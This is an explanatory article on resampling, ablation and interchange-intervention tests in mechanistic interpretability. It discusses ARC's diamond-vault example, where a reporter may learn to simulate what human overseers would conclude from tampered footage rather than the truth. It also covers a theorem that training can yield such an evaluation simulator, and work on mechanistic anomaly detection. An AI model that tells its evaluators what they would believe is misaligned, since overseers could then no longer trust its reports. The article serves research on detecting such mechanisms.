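# Resampling tests of whether a model's correct answers come from the intended mechanism

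## Why can't correct answers show which mechanism produced them?

In a resampling test, an experimenter runs a trained neural network on one input, overwrites part of its internal computation with values from a run on a different input, and checks whether the output changes. These tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes as the search for intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify the opaque workings of a model. Researchers use them to investigate whether a network's correct answers come from the mechanism its designers intended. Ordinary testing leaves this open because a different mechanism could give the same answers on every example anyone has checked. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) points out that labels are often enough to verify an output,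 but nobody can reliably tell whether a normal or an anomalous mechanism produced it.

### Activations, graphs and interventions

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. Its constants, called weights, usually start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs match the training examples. When the trained network runs, the weights stay fixed, and each internal part takes a value, called its activation, that depends on the input.

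A computational graph is a drawing of such a calculation, with a node for each step and an arrow wherever one step's result feeds another. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses a small network as its running example. The network first computes A = f₀(x) + x and then the output y = f₁(A) + A. The input x can reach the output by four routes: through both f₀ and f₁, through f₀ alone, through f₁ alone, or through only the two additions. The same function can be drawn in other ways, such as by merging f₀ and the first addition into a single node or by splitting f₀ into thousands of nodes. Any claim about "a part" of a network therefore depends on how the network is drawn.

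Intervening on a graph means setting a node to a chosen value and recomputing everything downstream. Observing activations shows which ones correlate with the output. But an activation can correlate with the output even if no later step uses it, so only an intervention can show whether the output depends on it.

### The diamond in the vault

The best-known illustration of the problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical building that holds a diamond, where an AI system operates many sensors and actuators to keep thieves out. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and computes what the camera will show next. People judge samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their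 judgements. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted footage people would like.

Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the theft, and the footage would look perfect in both cases. Yet the predictor's internal state must somehow reflect the theft, since otherwise it could hardly have predicted what a tampered camera would show. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would help against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also dislike the prospect of owners having to keep adding sensors to guard against their own security system.

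They instead attach a second model, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy scenes, where a weak AI runs the actuators, so that any tampering is blatant and people can label every scene with confidence. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly when the scenes get hard.

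Suppose the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. Fixing the observed variables gives probabilities for the rest. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point, whereas a person's has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". One possible reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the person's by going through the points, finding the diamond, and looking up which of the person's options covers its location. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, ignores nearly all of the predictor's state and uses only the footage, the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would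 conclude.

On every training scene, a person who sees the footage draws the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, the error score that training reduces. On a scene where a camera has been doctored well enough to fool a person, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

The direct translator computes the intended function, the one the designers want, which stays correct even on inputs they cannot check. The human simulator computes a merely matching function, which agrees with the intended one on the training distribution (the range of inputs the training examples come from) but differs from it elsewhere. There are endless merely matching functions, and most are silly. For example, a reporter could answer correctly in every year except 2022 and say "banana" then. Christiano and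 colleagues set such cases aside because they expected the usual training pressure against needlessly complicated functions to rule them out. The human simulator is a more serious concern because it is a natural function to learn, given that the labels came from people looking at footage. If those people make even one mistake, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator because it reproduces the mistake.

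Paul Christiano had earlier drawn the same contrast under other names. A model that learns to answer questions about video may translate its picture of the world into language (the "intended" model), or it may predict what the people who supplied the training answers would write (the "instrumental" model). Christiano worried that the instrumental model might well be simpler. A good model of the world already includes people and how they talk, so predicting what they would say requires little extra, while the intended model has to contain the meaning of the words.

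Better labels can expose one unintended mechanism and still miss another. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the scene. Say the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the training question wrong, and the direct translator gets it right. A third reporter, which simulates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred, also gets it right, but it fails once a plan goes beyond anything a human could have understood.

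*Split Personality Training* (2026) relies on the same kind of asymmetry in language models. The model that writes the training data sees both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions and can tell which response came from which, so a reviewer who sees only the response could not have written the same data. This should remove the crudest simulator but, by the argument about the hundred vulnerabilities, may not remove one that is good at inferring the hidden instructions from the response. Christiano and colleagues conclude that data alone will not rule out bad reporters in the worst case, and they propose penalties meant to make such reporters harder to learn.

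The vault example is a worst-case argument. In ARC's method, one player proposes a training strategy and the other describes a situation in which it fails, and any coherent situation counts, however unlikely. The example therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. The report says nobody knows which reporter gradient descent (the usual training procedure) would find. ARC's follow-up to the 2021 report, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, says there is very little reason to expect the human simulator to be the easier reporter to learn in small artificial versions of the vault.

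### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the training situation with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and the score it receives. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. In their simplest case, a weather reporter reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and must say whether the sun was shining. No instrument records sunshine, so the developers cannot score the answer against the truth, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

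An agent is honest if it gives the answer that is most probable according to its own model of the world. An evaluator, which may be a person or some other mechanism, gives an answer one point if it matches the evaluator's own best guess and zero otherwise. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy earns the highest possible expected score on each of them. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always answers with the evaluator's best guess. It generalizes the human simulator to evaluators that need not be human.

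Suppose the evaluator never errs on the training distributions but errs on at least one distribution outside them. Suppose also that the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that are robustly capable in training. Then the strategy may output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two scoring rules. Rule U rewards the answer that is most probably true given what the agent observes, and rule U′ rewards the answer that the evaluator would give. Since the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same policies are optimal under both rules there. An agent that is optimal under U′ on every distribution is therefore also optimal under U in training, so an indifferent strategy has no reason to reject it. But on the distribution where the evaluator errs, the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

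Even with flawless feedback, an agent may turn out to be an evaluation simulator. A companion theorem shows that this outcome is certain for every robustly capable agent if evaluators make learnable mistakes in training, meaning that the agent's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. The theorem requires some technical conditions, including that the agent's answer affects the world only through the score.

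Friedl and colleagues also prove that, for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to identify the truth, the honest answers and the true answers are the same, so rewarding true answers does reward honesty as long as the feedback is right. The remaining problem is generalisation. In their example, a model learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every label is accurate, the model may have learned either to judge the code or to predict the engineer, and both give the same answers until somebody submits code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot.

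The proof is short and relies mainly on the assumption that the training strategy is indifferent between two agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem does not apply to a strategy known to favour honest agents, and it gives no probability for the bad outcome. It also assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and it covers only questions about the values of those variables. These assumptions make the developers' task easier. Without shared variables, the mismatch between the predictor's net and the person's returns, and it becomes unclear what an honest answer is.

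The theorem shows that feedback that depends only on behaviour cannot provide certainty. The two agents in the proof have the same outputs throughout training, but the proof does not require them to have the same activations. Friedl and colleagues would like others to try feedback from interpretability methods, among other things.

### Narrow, local reasons

ARC's follow-up report proposes finding the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera in a set of trusted scenes, then checking whether it appears in each new scene for that reason or another. Normally the image is steady because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a perfect-looking fake between two frames of video, the image is just as steady, but the normal explanation no longer applies.

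A second example from ARC uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. Two sensors sit at different points, and in all the training data the second fires exactly 200 steps after the first because a single glider has passed from one to the other. Later, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing, so the readings are identical even though the mechanism is different. Researchers can also practise telling mechanisms apart in language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses models trained to show both a normal and an anomalous behaviour, and fits its detectors on easy cases with correct labels.

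All of this depends on what counts as a reason. One definition usable in experiments is that a relationship between a network's input and output holds for narrow, local reasons if a small, specified part of the computation guarantees it, whatever the rest does.

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, describes a toy network that receives three numbers. Node A checks whether the first is greater than 3, node B checks whether the second is, and node D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. Another node, C, doesn't affect the answer. Nodes A and D are enough to guarantee the relationship "if the first number is greater than 3, the output is true". On the input (5, 6, 7), for example, A is true, so the output is the same whatever value B takes. The broader relationship "the output is true exactly when at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3" needs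 A, B and D, but not C. There can also be more than one sufficient reason for the output on a given input, since on (5, 6, 7) node B would have been enough without A.

Let s(x) be the activations of the named part on input x, let r(x) be the activations of the rest, and let the output be F(s(x), r(x)). The relationship holds locally if it survives in F(s(x), r) for every value r that the rest might take. A similar idea in work on explaining classifiers is the "sufficient reason", a set of input features that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that, for a common type of network with n inputs and a probabilistic version of the notion, approximating the size of the smallest sufficient reason to within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for any ε > 0, so no efficient general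 method exists unless P = NP. Internal parts are a different case from input features, but the result suggests why researchers usually propose a part on other evidence and then test it, instead of searching for the smallest part that would be sufficient.

If "every value that the rest might take" included absurdly large numbers, hardly any claim about a real network would hold, because such numbers break the computation wherever they are inserted. Redwood Research argues that people who call a component unimportant usually mean only that its activations carry no information that the behaviour needs about the current input. The behaviour may still depend on those activations having their usual size and spread.

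Resampling tests that claim almost word for word. Draw a second input x′ at random from the same dataset, leave the named part as it was on x, and give the rest the activations it had on x′. Then compare

F(s(x), r(x)) with F(s(x), r(x′)),

and repeat over many pairs. The replacement values are ones that the rest really does produce, so they have the usual size and spread, but whatever they encode is now about the wrong input. If the named part secures the relationship, the relationship survives. If the rest was supplying something that the output needed, the relationship starts to fail on those pairs where x and x′ differ in the relevant respect.

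The answer depends on the dataset that supplies x and x′. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make the dataset part of the definition of a behaviour because a component can do quite different things on different distributions. A reason that holds across a thousand untampered vault scenes may not hold in scenes with tampering.

Even on those scenes, the two reporters should respond differently to the experiment. The direct translator gets its answer by translating the predictor's variables for the diamond's position, so the answer would still match that position if footage from another scene replaced the predicted footage. The human simulator gets its answer by modeling a person watching the predicted footage, so the same swap would break the match.

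## What does resampling a component show that deleting or averaging it does not?

Resampling is one of several kinds of ablation. Each overwrites a component's activation with a different value, and the choice of value can make the same component look essential or useless.

### Five replacements

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the common ablation methods in one notation. A(x) is a component's activation on input x, and M(x, a) is the model's output on x with that component set to a. The unmodified model computes M(x, A(x)), and each kind of ablation replaces A(x) with something else.

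| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The behaviour needs nothing from the component, not even a constant signal. |
| Mean | The average of A over a dataset | The behaviour needs nothing from the component beyond its average value. |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) plus random noise | The behaviour tolerates errors of this size in the component's value. |
| Resample | A(x′), for a random input x′ from the dataset | The behaviour survives with any of the component's usual values, whichever input they came from. |
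| Optimal | The constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the original ones | The rest of the model can produce the behaviour if the component holds some well-chosen constant. |

A component's activation is the sum of its average over a dataset and a remainder that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, while mean ablation removes only the remainder. Suppose the next word of every sentence in a dataset should be a name, and one component always sends the same signal, "a name comes next". Zeroing that component could ruin the answers, but averaging or resampling it would change nothing, because the signal is the same for every sentence.

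Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the current input, and partial otherwise. Adding noise is a partial ablation because the noisy activation still carries information about the input. Counterfactual ablation takes the activation from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. It is also partial, because the matched input shares most of its words with the original.

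No formula gives the optimal constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the value by gradient descent to bring the ablated model's outputs as close as possible to the original model's.

### Two bits that always agree

Suppose a model receives two bits, s and w, which are always equal in the data. Half the inputs are (0, 0), with correct answer 0, and half are (1, 1), with correct answer 1. The model outputs 1 if s + w is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so it gets every input right. Suppose we then ablate w.

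| Replacement for w | Sum when s = 0 | Sum when s = 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, so the output is 0 | 1, so the output is 1 | 100% |
| 0.5, the mean | 0.5, so the output is 1 (wrong) | 1.5, so the output is 1 | 50% |
| w from a random input | 0 or 1, so the output is wrong half the time | 1 or 2, so the output is 1 | 75% |

With w set to 0, the sum is just s, which falls on the correct side of the threshold both times. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that the model does not use w. With w set to its mean, that value alone reaches the threshold, so the model outputs 1 on every input and is right on half of them. This result by itself would suggest that the model cannot do the task without w.

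Under resampling, inputs with s = 1 stay correct whatever w is. Inputs with s = 0 stay correct if the random input supplies a 0 and go wrong if it supplies a 1. The accuracy is therefore ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. This matches how the model works, because either bit can switch the output on by itself.

The first two figures depend heavily on the threshold. If it were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the model would need both bits to be 1 and would still get all the data right. Zeroing w would then give 50% and averaging it 100%, the reverse of before. Resampling would give 75% again, with the errors now falling on the inputs where s = 1.

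Optimal ablation agrees with zero ablation here, because any constant from −0.5 up to (but not including) 0.5 leaves the original model's accuracy at 100%. Adding Gaussian noise gives an accuracy of about 92% with a standard deviation of 0.5 and about 58% with a standard deviation of 5.

### The argument for resampling

Redwood Research prefers resampling for testing the claim that a component doesn't matter, partly because the component may never equal zero or its mean. In the example, w is always 0 or 1 and never its mean of 0.5, so training did not constrain how the model responds to 0.5.

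An atypical value can also raise or lower measured performance for irrelevant reasons. Redwood Research imagines a model that predicts numbers and happens to predict higher ones when a certain module is set to its mean. Even if the module is irrelevant, averaging it makes it look useful on data where the model usually guesses too high, because the errors grow. The same ablation improves the predictions on data where the model usually guesses too low.

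Redwood Research's remaining reason concerns variation. Suppose a model trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, has three modules. It normally relies on the first two, but if the second is switched off it falls back on the third and does almost as well. Zeroing the second module triggers the fallback, so the module seems to do nothing. Resampling leaves it apparently working but with a value from the wrong input, and performance drops. Real models have something like this too. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, cite earlier findings that backup attention heads compensate when researchers ablate important ones. (An attention head is a part of a language model that moves information from one word's position to another's.)

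Resampling avoids these problems because it cuts only w's link to the current input, so w is still 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Each component keeps its usual distribution, but their joint distribution changes. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) never occur in the data, and resampling produces them in half of all runs.

The same issue arises when an experimenter resamples several components at once. Say two components always hold equal values, and a later step checks that they match. The check still passes if both replacements come from the same random input, but sometimes fails if they come from different inputs. Redwood Research considers both experiments reasonable but says they test slightly different hypotheses, and that independent sampling tests the more specific one because it allows more swaps. Redwood does not sample every unimportant node separately, because the set of nodes depends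 on how one draws the graph and because it wants later steps to receive inputs with at least some of their normal correlations.

### Correlated components and correlated features

The unnatural combinations also make resampling informative. A second model that outputs s and ignores w gets all the data right, as the two-bit model does, and in both models w correlates perfectly with the output. Zeroing w leaves both at 100% accuracy. Resampling w lowers the two-bit model's accuracy to 75% but leaves the second model's at 100%. Resampling s in the second model lowers its accuracy to 50%. Resampling can therefore show which of two components the output depends on, even if they hold identical values on every input in the dataset.

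Resampling can't show which of two features a component detects if the features always occur together in the dataset. Suppose a head becomes active on questions, and in the dataset every question ends with a question mark and no other sentence does. The head might be detecting questions or question marks. Resampling inserts the values that the head had on other sentences from the dataset. Those values are the same under both hypotheses, so the results are too, however many times the experimenter resamples. The experimenter needs a sentence with only one of the features, such as a question without a question mark.

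In the vault example, a dataset without tampered scenes leaves the same ambiguity between "the diamond is there" and "the footage shows a diamond".

### Does resampling measure missing information or misleading information?

Li and Janson object that an ablation can do damage either by deleting information the model needed or by "spoofing" later steps, which means inserting false information. A spoofed model may treat the current input as a different one. It may also receive a contradictory mixture that no training input produced, and later activations can then stop making sense. In their view, only the damage from deleting information measures how important the component is.

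Li and Janson propose optimal ablation as a way to minimise spoofing, and they prove that it does the least damage of any total ablation. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at a. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimises g. Resampling inserts values independently of the current input, so its loss is an average of g over those values, which can't be lower than g's minimum. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so they can't do better. The optimal constant carries no information about the input either, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage under the other methods entirely to spoofing. In the two-bit model, the whole 25-point loss under resampling is spoofing, because fixing the component at 0 causes no loss.

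Li and Janson ablated parts of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on indirect object identification, a task where the model has to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave the ball to" with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling, and 11.1% as much as zeroing. They also searched for circuits, ablating everything outside them. At 1,000 edges, the circuits found with optimal ablation had 88% lower loss than those found with resampling and 62% lower loss than those found with mean ablation.

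Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) report an extreme case of spoofing in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They tested a circuit that other researchers had found in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, for recalling which of three sports a famous athlete plays. They kept the circuit's edges intact and ablated the model's other edges. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, it scored roughly the 33% expected from random guessing. Under resampling, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because each replacement activation came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so gave the model evidence for a wrong answer.

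Miller and colleagues call this resample ablation, but because they paired the prompts deliberately, it is closer to what Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation. If the replacement athletes had been drawn at random from an even mix of the three sports, a model that just reported the replacement's sport would have scored about 33%. The 0% also doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

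The reply to the objection is that different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that does exactly what a known program specifies, because a compiler wrote its weights. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge matters only because it carries the position of each character, and positions are the same for every string. Resampling that edge changes nothing, so the edge is left out of the circuit under resampling, but zeroing it destroys the position signal, so it is included under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used or approximated resampling, but scored them against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resampling circuit, and made all three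 work on edges, every one recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task".

An experimenter has to decide whether working out the position counts as part of the behaviour. Resampling has an advantage for identifying which mechanism produced an answer. A narrow, local reason must guarantee the relationship whatever the rest of the network does. Optimal ablation shows whether the relationship holds when the rest is fixed at some suitable constant, which is a much weaker condition. Resampling shows how often the relationship holds as the rest takes on its usual values. In the two-bit model, s determines the answer when w is 0 but not when w is 1. Resampling therefore reveals that s alone doesn't guarantee the output, which optimal ablation fails to show.

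A drop under resampling shows that the output depends on the component. Li and Janson's objection still applies, though, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much information the component contributes on ordinary inputs.

### How far the scores move

Miller and colleagues list six choices in testing a circuit: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to insert, which word positions to ablate, whether to destroy or restore the normal signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same set of choices.

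The main case is the best-known circuit for the indirect-object task. The score is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names when only the circuit is intact, divided by the same gap in the full model. Logits are the numbers a model gives to candidate next words before turning them into probabilities. The circuit's discoverers had reported a score of 87%, using mean ablation on nodes.

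But they had defined the circuit by its edges. Ablating only the nodes outside a circuit leaves every connection between the remaining nodes in place, including those the circuit doesn't contain. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside it at the specified word positions, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every word position also lowered the scores.

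The score also depended on whether averaging or dividing came first. The discoverers averaged the gaps over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 80%, while averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. On the real data, averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a reasonable average score but match the model on few prompts.

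A circuit for completing documentation in Python code, found in a four-layer model, was sensitive in the same way. When edges were ablated, it scored much better with mean values than with resampled ones. Miller and colleagues remark that the researchers who found the circuit had resampled nodes, and might have trusted it significantly less if they had resampled edges.

Node and edge tests of the same circuit can give very different scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They tested each circuit once with only its chosen edges and once with every outgoing edge from the nodes where those edges start. Including the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the indirect-object circuit, the node test had given the lower score, so the direction of the error isn't predictable. In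 both cases, the node test evaluated a larger circuit than the one researchers had proposed.

In other recent experiments, the choice of ablation affects the results to varying degrees. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small, and includes a simple method that ranks heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. The score is the chance that a true backup ranks above a head that isn't one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The simple method scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with Gaussian replacements and 0.753 with means. The paper's own method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four, which suggests that a better experimental design can matter more than the replacement value. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean-ablating either of two groups of heads lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished the groups.

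Zeroing a component and replacing it with its mean sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Setting those heads to zero lowered accuracy by 40.6 points, and setting them to their means lowered it by 36.3. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6 points.

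### Random controls

Any intervention might do some damage simply by disturbing the network, whatever value it inserts. Researchers can estimate this damage by ablating random components that match the selected ones in number, and preferably in kind and layer.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, chose five GPT-2 heads using half the examples of a copying task and tested them on the other half. Zeroing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412 per head, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets did as much damage as the chosen heads. But this doesn't show that the heads are specialised for copying. Huang also tested whether the gap between their effects on copying and arithmetic was larger than for random heads. The result was suggestive at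 first (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

Huang also found a mistake in existing code for zeroing a head. The code set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had already mixed all its heads together. Results from the mistaken and corrected versions were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their top five heads had none in common.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested whether heads selected on artificial prompts also matter for ordinary language. They selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts that varied the numbers of two symbols, then zeroed them while the model judged which of two statements had more reports in its favour. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 when they zeroed random sets of heads matched by size and layer. On the artificial prompts, they also inserted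 a head's average activation from prompts with the opposite count and checked that the model's preference moved towards that count by the right amount. Li and Janson regard such a push towards another input's answer as contamination, but here it is the intended effect. Zeroing heads could lower accuracy simply by disrupting the model, whereas disruption is unlikely to move a preference in a predicted direction by a predicted amount.

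Random controls can be unreliable. In one Pythia experiment in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), ablating the selected heads caused a loss of 38 points. Ablating random heads from the same layers caused an average loss of 21 points, but individual draws ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1. Many of the selected heads were in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads did serious damage.

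Doing more damage than random components is also fairly weak evidence that a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models. On most tasks, zeroing a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main building block of these models) hurt performance more than zeroing a matched random set. But zeroing a different task's circuit hurt about as much. The task's own circuit did only 0.7 or 5.4 points more damage on average, depending on the extraction method. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusions. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 27 to 29 points, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

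All these controls ablate other components. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, instead disturb the same component by the same amount in a meaningless direction. Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average, which amounts to adding the difference between the two. They shuffled the entries of that difference, which keeps its size but scrambles its content, and ran both versions on 50,000 images. In MambaVision-T, an image classifier, accuracy under the two versions differed by less than 0.05 percentage points, averaged over its blocks. In two other image models, the real ablation reduced accuracy more than the shuffled one, by up to 4.2 points in one and 1.0 point in the other, so the method can detect when content matters. Part of the contrast arises because removing any single block of MambaVision does little damage.

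Resampling needs this kind of control even more than averaging does, because it disturbs a component more. The average squared distance between an activation and the mean is the variance. Between two independently drawn activations it is twice the variance, so a typical resampling disturbance is about √2 times as large. In the example with bits, averaging always moves w by 0.5, a squared distance of 0.25, while resampling moves it by 1 in half of cases, an average squared distance of 0.5. When Kousar and Zia resampled MambaVision-T's blocks, the ranking of the blocks by damage was almost the same as under mean ablation, but resampling did significantly more damage in seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less in none. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from the size of the change rather than from the other input's content.

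## How does swapping one intermediate value between two inputs test a proposed algorithm?

Resampling can show that an output depends on a component, but not what the component computes. A network that always adds three numbers, a, b and c, correctly might start by adding a and b or by adding b and c, and nobody could tell which from its answers. Stanford AI Lab uses a network like this to explain the interchange intervention, which tests a guess about an intermediate value by moving that value from a run on one input to a run on another.

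Suppose a researcher thinks a certain node holds a + b. They choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7).

1. They run the network on the source and record the node's value. If the guess is right, the value is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. They run the network on the base, overwrite the node with the recorded value, and recompute everything downstream.
3. They make the same swap in the proposed algorithm. Its intermediate sum becomes 9, it adds the base's third number, 3, and the output is 12.
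4. They check whether the network also outputs 12.

If the node holds b + c, the swap brings in 5 + 7 = 12, and the network adds the base input's first number, 1, and outputs 13. The correct totals for the two inputs are 6 and 16, so the network is unlikely to output 13 by accident.

This pair of inputs can distinguish a node that computes a + b from one that computes b + c, but not one that computes b + c from one that computes a + c. A better source input can distinguish all the combinations, assuming that the rest of the network adds whatever the node leaves out.

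| What the node holds | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| b + c | 13 | 12 |
| a + c | 13 | 11 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 8 |
| c | 10 | 10 |
| a + b + c | 16 | 13 |
| Nothing the output needs | 6 | 6 |

An explanation passes the swap test only if the output changes to the particular new value that the proposed algorithm predicts, whereas it passes a resampling test if the output stays correct when supposedly irrelevant parts change.

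### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and count the matches. Let N be the network and H the part under test, and let A be the proposed algorithm and V the variable that H supposedly holds. Write N[H ← H(s)](b) for the network's output on base b when H has its value from source s, and A[V ← V(s)](b) for the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. For a set P of base–source pairs, interchange intervention accuracy is

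IIA = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[ N[H ← H(s)](b) = A[V ← V(s)](b) ],

where the sum runs over the pairs (b, s) in P, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA equals the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Geiger and colleagues point out this special case in *Causal Abstraction*. Ordinary accuracy therefore tests only the pairs where b = s, and a network can get all of those right but fail on pairs where the inputs differ.

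### When is an algorithm a faithful simplification of a network?

The theory behind the test treats the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons and a rule for translating their activations into the variable's value. Some neurons may belong to no group.

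Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the network if two procedures give the same result for every intervention I that the alignment covers. The first is to set some of the aligned neurons, run the network, and translate all the resulting activations. The second is to translate the intervention and carry it out in the algorithm. In symbols, τ(N under I) = A under ω(I), where N is the network, A is the algorithm, τ translates activations, and ω translates interventions.

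The algorithm is simpler than the network because it can drop neurons, merge several neurons into one variable, and merge values whose differences don't matter. But merging values can go wrong. Suppose a small network finds the larger of two positive numbers. It computes x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂, replaces any negative result with 0, and outputs half the sum. For (5, 3), it outputs (2 + 0 + 8)/2 = 5.

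A natural algorithm for this task checks which number is larger and copies it. Geiger and colleagues present that algorithm as an abstraction of the network, after merging all the values of the two difference neurons into a yes-or-no variable. The algorithm and the network agree on every ordinary input, but they disagree after a swap. With (5, 3) as the base and (1, 9) as the source, the swap sets the base's difference neurons to 0 and 8, so the network outputs half of 0 + 8 + 8, which is 8. In the algorithm, the same swap sets the variable to "the second number is larger", so the output is the base's second number, 3. This mismatch rules the algorithm out under the paper's own definition. An algorithm that does pass computes the size of the gap, adds it to the sum and halves the result, without determining which number is larger.

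In a small enough task, researchers can check every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for hierarchical equality, a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. There are therefore 81² = 6,561 possible swaps for each intermediate result, and 81³ = 531,441 for swapping both at once, each from its own source input. The network and the algorithm gave the same output for every swap.

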